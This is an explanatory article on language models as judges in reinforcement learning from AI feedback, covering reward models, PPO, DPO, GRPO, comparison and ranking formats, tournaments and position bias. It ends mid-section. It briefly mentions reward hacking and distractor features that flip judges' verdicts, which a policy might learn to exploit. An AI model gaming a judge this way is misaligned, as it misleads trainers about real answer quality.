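# General-purpose and closed-source language models as judges in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

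## Reward models, AI feedback and the judge's place in training

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on the judgements of another model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and those comparisons guide its further training. Both methods are used for qualities that a simple program can't check, such as whether a summary is good or a reply helpful. Mathematics and code often need no judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how trainers in these areas reward a model for reaching the known solution or passing a set of tests.

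The model in training is the policy, and any model that evaluates the policy's answers is a judge. RLAIF systems usually train a reward model on the judge's verdicts. The reward model is a separate network that returns a numerical score for an answer. A trainer can also leave out the reward model and have a capable general-purpose model judge each batch of answers during training. That judge may be a commercial model that the trainer can access only through its vendor's service.

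### One prompt through RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. One of its example prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts like this, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting model for reinforcement learning.

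The starting model then writes several stories about the bear, which differ because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A contractor ranks four to nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These comparisons are noisy, since the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

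Reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many stories that no contractor will ever read. OpenAI therefore trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

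Suppose the reward model gives one bear story 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring story. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the contractor's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor agreed with the prediction and 1.31 if not. A disagreement pushes the two scores nearly three times as hard as an agreement does. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where their differences best match the contractors' choices. Only differences count, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

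In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy starts as a copy of the starting model. It writes a new story, and the reward model scores it. An update to the policy's weights then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this stage. PPO trains another network, the value model, to estimate what reward to expect at each point in an answer. The advantage is how much better or worse the answer does than that estimate, and it sets the direction and size of the update. To keep each update small, PPO cuts it off for a word once the word's probability has moved more than a set fraction from what it was when the policy wrote the answer.

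The score has one deduction, a penalty for straying from the starting model:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a particular story, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the story loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the deduction is usually called the "KL penalty". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method, already used the penalty and had people pick the best of four answers. A reward model is most dependable on text like its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to that data. This limits reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its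 rating without giving better answers.

### Replacing the human raters, then the reward model

RLAIF began by changing only the raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without collecting human labels for harm. Their policy wrote two answers to each prompt in a set designed to provoke harmful replies. They then asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better satisfied a given written principle. They wrote about ten such principles, the "constitution" of the title. They mixed these comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before.

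In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) call this design canonical RLAIF, and they ran it at Google with AI labels only. For summaries of Reddit posts, the judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model with no special training in rating. The researchers gave it a post with two candidate summaries and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2". A result of 0.6 and 0.4 carries more information than a bare vote for the first summary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it trains the reward model to place the two scores about 0.4 apart, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.405, whereas a bare vote trains it only to push them further apart. Lee and colleagues describe this training as a form of distillation. Afterward, a reward model built from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small does all the scoring.

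That reward model grows stale, in Lee and colleagues' term, because it was trained on the initial policy's answers, and the policy's new answers resemble those less and less as training proceeds. A trainer can periodically collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model, but this is slow. Lee and colleagues' alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 as the policy produces it, and the rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward. In their tests, direct RLAIF matched or outperformed the canonical form.

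The direct form also changes when the judge is used and how much. In canonical RLAIF, the judge finishes labelling before reinforcement learning starts, so losing access to it after that would not interrupt training. In the direct form, training cannot proceed without the judge's scores. The summary data of Lee and colleagues held about 92,000 pairs, and the judge read each pair in both orders, so the labelling took at most about 184,000 readings. Their reinforcement learning made eight passes through roughly 117,000 posts. If the policy writes one summary per post on each pass, a direct judge has to score more than 900,000 summaries.

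A trainer can do without a reward model and still have no live judge. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the policy straight to a stock of comparisons. As Wang and colleagues explain, the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution, and from it one can express the reward through the policy itself: β times the logarithm of the probability ratio in the penalty above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is

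P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log ratio for A − β × log ratio for B)

and training raises this probability for every pair in which A won. The policy need not write anything during the process. The comparisons must still come from people or from a judge, however, and in the standard form of DPO they are complete before training starts. DPO therefore removes the reward model without removing the need for a source of preferences.

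### The group as its own baseline

PPO is expensive. With it, Wang and colleagues note, a trainer has to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek went on to use for its larger systems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the motive: a value model is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO has none. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, called a group, and the group's own rewards supply the baseline:

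advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four bear stories score 3, 5, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5.5 and their standard deviation is √(13/4), or about 1.80. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, so the update makes the whole story that scored 8 more probable and the whole story that scored 3 less probable. The probabilities of the other two change only a little.

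This calculation cancels some of a judge's errors and amplifies others. A judge that is two points too strict with all four stories produces the same advantages, because the mean also falls by two points. But the division removes the scale of the gaps between scores. Scores of 5.4, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.6 give advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be noise, affects the policy as much as the gap between 3 and 8 did. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

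Later systems have changed the recipe for similar reasons. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, to avoid inflating small differences. Mistral's Magistral uses a standard deviation computed over a whole batch of prompts. Both systems also drop the KL penalty. They learned largely from problems with checkable answers, where a bad answer is less likely to receive a high reward, so they are weak evidence that a policy trained on a judge's ratings can do without the penalty.

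GRPO fits well with a judge that the trainer queries directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. The judge therefore only needs to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, not keep a constant standard across prompts. The book also notes that trainers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than other methods use, which gives the judge more to score. The trainer's own machines have much less to run, because GRPO has no value model and the judge runs on a vendor's computers. They hold only the policy and the starting model, or just the policy if there is no KL penalty.

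### Trained or general, closed or open

Discussions of AI judges often run two choices together. One is whether the judge has had training for the judging task at hand. A trained reward model has; a general judge has not, and works from a prompt that describes what to look for. The other choice is who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A trainer can download an open-weight model, store it and run it, whereas a closed model stays with its vendor. The two choices are independent, and all four combinations are possible:

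| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained for the task** | PaLM 2 Extra-Small fitted to comparisons as a reward model | OLMo 3 fitted to comparisons as a reward model |
| **General** | PaLM 2 Extra-Small prompted to rate answers from 1 to 10 | OLMo 3 prompted to rate answers from 1 to 10 |

Lee and colleagues built both of the closed examples. For their canonical runs, they trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on comparisons. For their direct runs, they prompted an instruction-tuned version of the same model without training it as a rater. Lee and colleagues worked at Google, so the judge was an in-house model for them. It was closed to outsiders because Google offered PaLM 2 through its Vertex AI cloud service but did not release the weights. Another laboratory that copied the direct method with PaLM 2 would have had to send every answer to Google for scoring.

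The OLMo 3 examples illustrate what its release permits. Its developers published the checkpoints from every stage of training, so anyone can use the finished model unchanged by giving it a rating prompt. They can also replace its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that returns a single number, and fit the result to comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3.

A training pipeline can contain more than one of these judges. In canonical RLAIF, a general judge labels the pairs and a trained reward model scores the policy. The two can come from different developers, so a closed commercial model could label the pairs used to train a reward model with open weights. If a downloadable reward model guides training better than a prompted commercial model, the cause may be its training for the task rather than its openness, so the result alone is not an argument against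 closed models. Lee and colleagues' comparison of direct and canonical RLAIF on summaries is less confounded, because PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the judgements in both.

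## How scores, comparisons and rankings become rewards

GRPO needs one number for each answer in a group. A judge can score each answer directly. It can also compare answers in pairs or rank the whole group, and the trainer then converts the comparisons or ranking into numbers.

### Eight stories judged three ways

Suppose the policy writes eight stories, A to H, about the bear that goes to the beach. The judge first reads each story alone and scores it from 1 to 10, which takes eight calls. It gives A and B an 8, H a 5 and the other five stories a 7. Subtracting the mean of 7 from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.87 gives A and B advantages of 1.15, H an advantage of −2.31 and the other five stories zero.

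The judge's probabilities can yield a finer score. Before a language model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible rating. The trainer can average the ratings with these probabilities as weights:

score = Σ k × P(k), for k from 1 to 10

Suppose the judge gives the rating 7 a probability of 0.6 for both C and D. For C, the remaining probability is 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 6, and for D it is 0.1 on 8 and 0.3 on 6. Weighting each rating by its probability gives C a score of 7.2 and D a score of 6.8, although the printed rating would most likely be 7 for both. Lee and colleagues scored summaries this way in direct RLAIF. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services do not return.

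In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and names the better one. A group of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight stories take 28 calls. An answer's reward is its win rate, which is its number of wins divided by n − 1. Suppose the stories are labeled A to H, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In every other pair, it prefers the story with the earlier letter. A, B and C then have six wins each, D has four, and H has none.

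A ranking takes a single call, in which the judge reads all eight stories and returns them in order. The trainer usually spaces the rewards evenly. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use this formula for writing tasks:

reward = (n − rank) / (n − 1)

The first story receives 1, the third 5/7 and the last 0. *RankBuffer* (2026) uses the same even spacing from −1 to 1, but GRPO's normalisation removes the difference between the two scales. Ranks can also enter the training loss directly, as in Oracle-RLAIF.

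| Story | Score | Advantage from score | Wins out of 7 | Advantage from wins | Rank | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.15 | 6 | 1.12 | 1 | 1.53 |
| B | 8 | 1.15 | 6 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.09 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.12 | 3 | 0.65 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.22 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 3 | −0.22 | 5 | −0.22 |
| F | 7 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 | 6 | −0.65 |
| G | 7 | 0 | 1 | −1.12 | 7 | −1.09 |
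| H | 5 | −2.31 | 0 | −1.57 | 8 | −1.53 |

Only the scores preserve the size of the gaps. H scores much lower than G, but in the other two formats it is just one step below. In a pairwise verdict, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. A complete ranking always produces the same eight advantages, from 1.53 to −1.53.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best story is excellent or merely the least bad. GRPO doesn't use this information even when it has scores, but the person running the training can. If every story were four points worse, they would see the mean score fall from 7 to 3, and could drop the prompt or look for a fault. Ranks would not show the drop, because their mean is the same in every group. For a similar reason, *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used outside benchmarks rather than its training rewards to tell whether the policy was improving.

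The number of calls needed for pairwise judging grows quickly with group size. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 calls, comparing every pair takes 120, and ranking them together takes one. *ArenaRL* (2026) calls exhaustive comparison intractable for training with large groups and uses it mainly as a standard for checking methods that need less computation. A ranking call is longer than the others because its prompt contains every answer. For a group of eight, the judge reads eight answers in total whether it scores them separately or ranks them together, but 56, counting repeats, when it compares every pair.

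### Whether comparing is easier than scoring

The usual argument for relative judgement is that a judge can tell which of two answers is better more reliably than it can score either one. Yang and colleagues add that a judge's scale may shift from one prompt to another, though this matters little in GRPO. Their more serious objection is that scores within a group often bunch together, like the five 7s above. This can get worse during training. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed scorer's ratings fell in a narrower range for answers from later in training, which made the answers harder to distinguish by score.

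Trained reward models can have the opposite problem, in which one answer may receive an extreme score. Niu and colleagues trace this to the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(δ), where δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The slope of this loss, σ(δ) − 1, is negative for every finite δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, and the scores can grow without limit unless something restrains them. If seven answers in a group have equal scores and the eighth is far above them, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and the other seven receive −0.38 each. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ranks caps the largest advantage at 1.53. A general judge confined to a scale from 1 to 10 needs this protection less.

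Niu and colleagues tested the argument by keeping the scorer fixed and changing only how its output became a reward. They used a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and two trained reward models. They converted each reward model's scores into ranks and trained the policy on the ranks. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, the policy's result rose from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with the other. The gains of 0.76 and 1.59 points come from the conversion alone, since neither reward model ever saw two answers together.

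Niu and colleagues then trained a ranker that reads several answers at once, and the policy reached 81.33. This gain is much larger, but the ranker had its own training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format. The result is also not evidence about general-purpose judges. The ranker reads four answers per call, so a group of eight takes two calls. On mathematics problems, the trainer merges the two lists by putting correct answers above wrong ones, and shorter correct answers above longer ones. Niu and colleagues estimated that 100 training steps took 79.1 GPU hours with the ranker and 85.5 with a reward model that scores each answer separately.

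In Niu and colleagues' control experiment on mathematics, most of the improvement from ranking did not depend on the ranker's judgement. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for correctness, averaged 36.3% on four benchmarks, and the ranker raised this to 38.0%. A random order that still placed every correct answer above every wrong one reached 37.5%. The benefit of ranking also disappeared in larger groups. Across a wider set of mathematics benchmarks, ranking led GRPO by a point with eight answers per prompt, but the two tied at 55.4% with sixteen. Larger groups are less likely to be all correct or all wrong, so GRPO has fewer ties for a ranking to break.

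Weak judges do not reliably benefit from seeing more answers at once. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 general models of at most 8 billion parameters to find the best of four answers. On average, the models were right 17.3% of the time when they scored answers separately, 19.7% when they compared pairs and 21.0% when they ranked all four. A random pick would be right 25% of the time. In a second test, five such models had to choose the best of up to 16 answers that one policy had written to the same prompt. Separate scores worked better here than pairs or rankings, whose results sometimes got worse as the number of answers grew. The second test more closely resembles GRPO, where all the answers in a group also come from one policy and tend to be alike.

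Comparison can also make a judge easier to mislead. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested answers with distractor features, which a judge favours but which do not improve the answer. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of judgements based on absolute scores. A policy could discover such features by itself during training, so a format that separates answers more sharply may also give more reward for features that do not improve them.

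### Tournaments and buffers

Several methods try to get the benefit of comparison without judging all 28 pairs. Yang and colleagues hold a knockout tournament within the group. In the simplest version, the trainer shuffles the eight stories into four matches, the winners meet in two more, and a final decides the champion, for a total of seven calls. A story earns a point for each win, so the champion has three points and the four first-round losers have none.

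A single tournament ranks the stories crudely, because the second-best story has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring the same as the worst. Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament with new draws and add up the points. Three tournaments take 21 calls, and four take 28, as many as judging every pair. In another version, the judge picks two winners from each set of four, and the tournament ends when two stories remain, which takes three calls.

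The resulting rewards are unevenly spaced. With a perfectly consistent judge, the best story earns three points in every knockout, while the second best averages 1.43 and the third best 1. The gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and last. Unlike a win rate, a tournament therefore concentrates the update on the group's best answer.

Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. The judge, the general-purpose open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, applied a rubric of criteria that GPT-4o had written for each prompt. All the methods used this judge and differed mainly in how they turned its verdicts into rewards. After 600 training steps, five methods based on scores averaged 38.98 on Deep Research Bench, and a method based on win rates over all pairs reached 46.25. Simple knockout tournaments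 ranged from 42.40 with one tournament per group to 52.28 with three.

Pairwise comparison had lost its lead by step 1,100, when all-pairs training stood at 50.57 and GDPO at 50.71. GDPO scores each criterion separately and normalises the results before adding them, so eight answers judged on five to seven criteria need 40 to 56 calls. The best tournament reached 55.09 by repeating the four-answer version eight times, which took 24 calls per group.

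More repeats did not consistently help. The simple knockout with three repeats led at step 600 but fell to 47.81 by step 1,100, while the version with four rose from 46.33 to 55.04. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance may account for much of the difference between tournament designs. The advantage over scoring is better supported. When a different model judged the policies from step 600, the best score-based method received 33.53, comparing all pairs received 35.50, and the tournaments received between 38.64 and 43.06.

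The number of judge calls is a poor guide to training time. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, training with scores took 11.48 hours, while training with a single tournament took 59.65, even though the tournament needs one fewer call per group than producing eight scores. Each match prompt contains two long reports, and a round can't begin until the previous one has finished. Training took 67.77 hours with three tournaments and 88.59 hours with comparisons of all pairs.

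*RankBuffer* cuts the number of comparisons by reusing old answers. For every prompt, it keeps a short list of earlier answers, ordered from worst to best. If the list holds four answers, a new story can fall into one of five intervals: below the worst, above the best or between two neighbours. The judge places each of the eight new stories separately, so these calls can run in parallel. It then ranks only the stories that share an interval. If three stories share one interval, two share another and the rest are alone, the full order takes ten calls.

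The buffer changes as the policy changes. A story that beats the best old answer can take the top place in the list, and crowded intervals gain a new dividing point. Old answers drop out if their neighbouring intervals stay empty for three passes through the data. Because the list carries over between passes, it recovers some of the information about progress that a ranking loses. By the end of training, the original answers had moved toward the bottom of the lists, and the policy's own answers filled most of the top.

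The *RankBuffer* experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts with an unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct model as judge. Over 4,000 groups of eight, the costs and the average scores on four benchmarks were:

| Method | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer, GRPO | 31,374 | 25.0 million | 53.06 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 84,000 | 157.3 million | 56.82 |
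| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 103,035 | 188.3 million | 56.38 |
| Buffer of earlier answers | 36,861 | 88.8 million | 57.27 |

The buffer needed about nine calls per group, close to the eight for scoring, but it used about 3.5 times as many tokens because each placement prompt contains the old answers as well as the new one. The old answers are needed because the result on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark fell from 82.80 to 51.93 when the judge saw only their labels.

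The table does not show which comparison method is best. *RRC* (2026) also proposes rewards from comparisons within a group, and its method averaged 57.71 in the *RankBuffer* tests, 1.33 points above the other all-pairs method. If two methods this similar can differ by that much, the gaps between the relative methods in the table mean little. The lead over the best score-based method is larger, at 3.83 points, but the judge that trained the policies also graded them on the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's particular preferences. One comparison method averaged only 51.61, below plain GRPO. It was adapted from a second method in *RRC*, which compares each answer with a fixed set of references.

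### Position bias, ties and cycles

A judge that sees several answers together may favour one because of its position in the prompt. Scoring each answer separately avoids this position bias. Wang, Brahman and colleagues report that their small models showed severe position bias when ranking lists of answers.

The standard remedy for position bias in pairwise comparisons is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge prefers response A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average, 0.6, is a fairer estimate because each response comes first once. If the judge returns only a winner, a trainer can count a response that wins in both orders as the winner and give each response half a win if the results split. For a group of eight responses, judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls.

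A cheaper option is to randomize the order, as Yang and colleagues do by reshuffling the answers before each round. This turns a consistent bias into noise that partly averages out over repeats. Without shuffling, a trainer who always puts the earlier letter first would give A the first position in all seven of its comparisons and H in none. This would not necessarily teach the policy anything false, because it can't choose which letter its answer gets. But if the trainer listed answers in the order they were finished, short ones would tend to come first, and a judge that favors the first position would end up favoring short answers.

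A list of eight stories has 40,320 possible orders, far too many to judge. The trainer can instead rotate the list one place at a time and average each story's ranks. Eight rotations put each story in each position once, but they require eight long calls instead of one.

Forced choices are unreliable when two answers are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers whose average scores differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Neither gap was statistically significant. The models still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. GRPO would treat such a verdict as a real difference in quality.

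Trainers can avoid this by allowing ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lets the judge answer "A", "B" or "TIE" and asks how confident it is. In a win rate, a tie can count as half a win for each answer. When the trainer converts win rates to ranks, tied answers can share the better rank or take the average of the ranks they occupy. The all-pairs method in the *RankBuffer* tests gives them the better rank, so two answers tied for first and the next answer receive ranks 1, 1 and 3. Averaging would give 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which keeps the sum of the ranks the same as in a group without ties.

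A judge can also be inconsistent by forming a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, generally more of them when the compared models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent. Answers from a single policy are also often close in quality, so cycles are likely in GRPO groups. Better instructions may not solve the problem, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and achieved only limited improvement.

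Win rates handle the cycle in the example sensibly, because A, B and C each have six wins and so receive the same reward. In a knockout, the draw can decide which of the three comes out ahead, and only repeated tournaments even this out. A trainer with verdicts on all the pairs can also count the cycles of three. In every set of three answers without a cycle, one answer beats the other two, and an answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets. For the eight stories, these counts add up to 55 of the 56 possible sets of three, so the group contains one cycle. A single ranking cannot reveal cycles, because the judge has to return a consistent order even if its pairwise preferences are inconsistent.

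## The view that a capable general model can judge without training

A trainer who prompts a general judge can skip two jobs: collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model to them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of websites, gives a practical reason for doing so. A general model brings frontier ability to the task, whereas a custom judge often needs more data and computing power than the trainer has. The wider case rests on four premises:

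- General models already predict human preferences well.
- A reward model goes stale as the policy moves away from the answers in its training data, while a general judge was never fitted to those answers.
- The criteria stand in a prompt, so the trainer can change them in minutes.
- When a better model comes out, the trainer can switch to it without collecting new comparisons.

### Predicting human preferences

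Lee and colleagues tested the first premise on pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared, keeping only the pairs on which the annotators felt highly confident. With its best prompt, PaLM 2 Large picked the same summary as the human annotator in 78.0% of pairs. This is close to the rate at which annotators of this dataset agree with one another, 73% to 77%, though the selection of confident pairs makes the comparison favor the model. For chat replies, agreement with people under the best prompts was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. Smaller models did worse on summaries, with PaLM 2 Small agreeing with people 73.8% of the time and PaLM 2 Extra-Small 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

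Later models did somewhat better. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten untrained judges on the same three kinds of task. When Llama 3.1 405B scored each answer separately, its scores agreed with people on 79.3% of summary pairs, 74.3% of helpfulness pairs and 81.6% of harmlessness pairs. Separate scores agreed with people more often than pairwise choices did, for every judge and task with results for both. On harmlessness, GPT-4 reached 79.1% with scores and 55.6% with choices. These results are evidence against the usual argument that comparing is easier than scoring. Position bias may explain part of the gap, because the paper averaged agreement over both orders of each pair, and a judge that always picked the first answer would get exactly 50%.

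The way a trainer reads out a model's judgement can matter as much as the choice of model. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, show the model one question and one answer, ask whether the answer is good, and take the probability of "Yes" as the score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

One of their examples is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. A correct version scored 0.67, and a version that returned 2 instead of 1 for the second number scored 0.35.

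Garg and colleagues tried this on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better. GPT-4o-mini gave the better answer the higher score 82.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 80.9% when it saw both answers and picked one, and only 54.4% when it wrote a score on a five-point scale, which often gives both answers the same number. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 77.7% with the "Yes" method. Skywork-Reward, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, beat Qwen in 14 of the benchmark's 23 categories, including mathematics and all six programming languages. It did worse in eight, four of which test whether a judge favours refusing harmful requests. The untrained models had a slight advantage because Garg and colleagues chose their prompts by trying them on 50 RewardBench examples per category.

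They then trained models on the models' own judgements. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote and scored four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair for DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of replies, rose from 68.0% to 78.2%. With pairs chosen by a reward model, Skywork-Reward, it rose to 77.4%. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 53.5 before training, 54.4 after training on its own judgements and 53.1 after training on the reward model's. With 500 questions per benchmark and one training run per method, these averages are too close to rank. A much weaker policy, Llama-3.2-1B, learned more from the reward model, averaging 14.9 against 13.2 with its own judgements.

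Untrained judges are also cheaper than people. Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices for reading each pair in both orders, and the human figure uses a Google annotation service's rates. The estimate leaves out the cost of training human annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labelling. It covers only labels for a reward model, not scores from a judge used directly during reinforcement learning.

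### Direct RLAIF

Direct RLAIF uses a general model's scores as the reward. For summaries, Lee and colleagues prompt the judge as "an expert summary rater" and ask for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The prompt then gives the Reddit post, the summary and the word "SCORE:". To get the reward, they average the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, an average of 7.2 becomes 0.38. The prompt for chat replies has the same structure but asks about helpfulness and honesty.

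The policy for summaries was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, fine-tuned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. The judge was the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which Lee and colleagues chose to save computing power. They trained the policy with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, and kept a KL penalty. Human evaluators then ranked its summaries against those from the baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning, and those from a policy trained by canonical RLAIF with the same small model as labeller.

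| Comparison | Task | First policy preferred | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF against baseline | Summaries | 74% | 65% |
| Canonical RLAIF, same-size labeller, against baseline | Summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Direct against same-size canonical RLAIF | Summaries | 60% | 56% |
| Direct RLAIF against baseline | Helpfulness | 66% | not reported |

Correcting for length matters because reinforcement learning tends to make the summaries longer, and people may prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. Direct RLAIF still beats canonical RLAIF after the correction, but its win rate falls from 60% to 56%.

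Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct method leads because it loses nothing in distillation and its judge does not go stale. They did not test these reasons separately, and position bias may also have contributed. The canonical labeller, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, compared pairs of summaries, and when the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same position again in 56% of cases. Averaging over both orders removes the bias but leaves little information in the labels for those pairs. The direct judge read one summary at a time, so position could not affect it. A larger labeller with less position bias might have narrowed the gap.

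### Why a reward model goes stale

Suppose a reward model was trained on comparisons of short, plain stories about the bear, and after some hundreds of updates the policy writes long stories full of dialogue. The reward model must now compare eight such stories, although its training data may not contain any pairs like them. It has to extrapolate, and measuring its accuracy on the old pairs would not reveal whether its new scores are wrong. The KL penalty slows the policy's drift away from the training stories but also limits how much the policy can improve.

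Lee and colleagues' experiment cannot show how much worse their canonical reward model became as the policy changed. The reward model was trained on pairs from an OpenAI dataset of summaries written by other models, so the policy's summaries were unfamiliar to it from the first step.

Work on DPO gives better evidence that fresh judgements help. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method called online AI feedback. At each training step, the current policy writes two answers, a general model picks the better one, and DPO uses the pair immediately. He et al. compared this with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs, using GPT-4-Turbo to judge how often each policy's answers beat reference answers. Fresh pairs raised the win rate from 67.2% to 78.5% on summaries, from 81.3% to 89.8% on helpfulness and from 77.9% to 83.6% on harmlessness.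 The helpful replies also grew from 275 to 654 characters, which may have influenced GPT-4-Turbo's judgements. But the harmless replies shrank from 115 to 45 characters and still won more often, so a preference for longer answers can't explain every gain.

A trainer could get the same benefit with a reward model by refitting it on fresh pairs. A general judge can also become less accurate as the policy changes. It doesn't become outdated from being fitted to early answers, but the policy can still produce answers unlike anything in the judge's own training data.

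### Changing the criteria or the judge

To make a reward model favour shorter answers, a trainer has to collect comparisons that favour them and retrain the model. With a general judge, the trainer can add one sentence of instructions instead. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function for training with a general judge, has a field for such instructions. The example instructions are to prefer concise answers, penalise emojis and reward citations. Lee and colleagues similarly switched their judge from summaries to chat replies by replacing the prompt.

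However, changing the prompt changes how the model judges, and even small changes can make it less accurate. When Lee and colleagues added eight worked examples to their detailed prompt for summaries, agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. Garg and colleagues deliberately gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the wrong prompts, such as a question about code when it was judging an answer about safety. Its average accuracy dropped from 77.7% to 58.4%, and its accuracy in mathematics was only 21.5%, far worse than guessing. A trainer can rewrite the criteria in minutes, but checking that the judge still agrees with people requires some answers that people have rated.

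For the fourth premise, the most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Every question came with its own list of weighted criteria. The judge read one answer, wrote a short critique for each criterion and ended with "True" or "False". The reward was

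reward = sum of the weights of all satisfied criteria / sum of all positive weights

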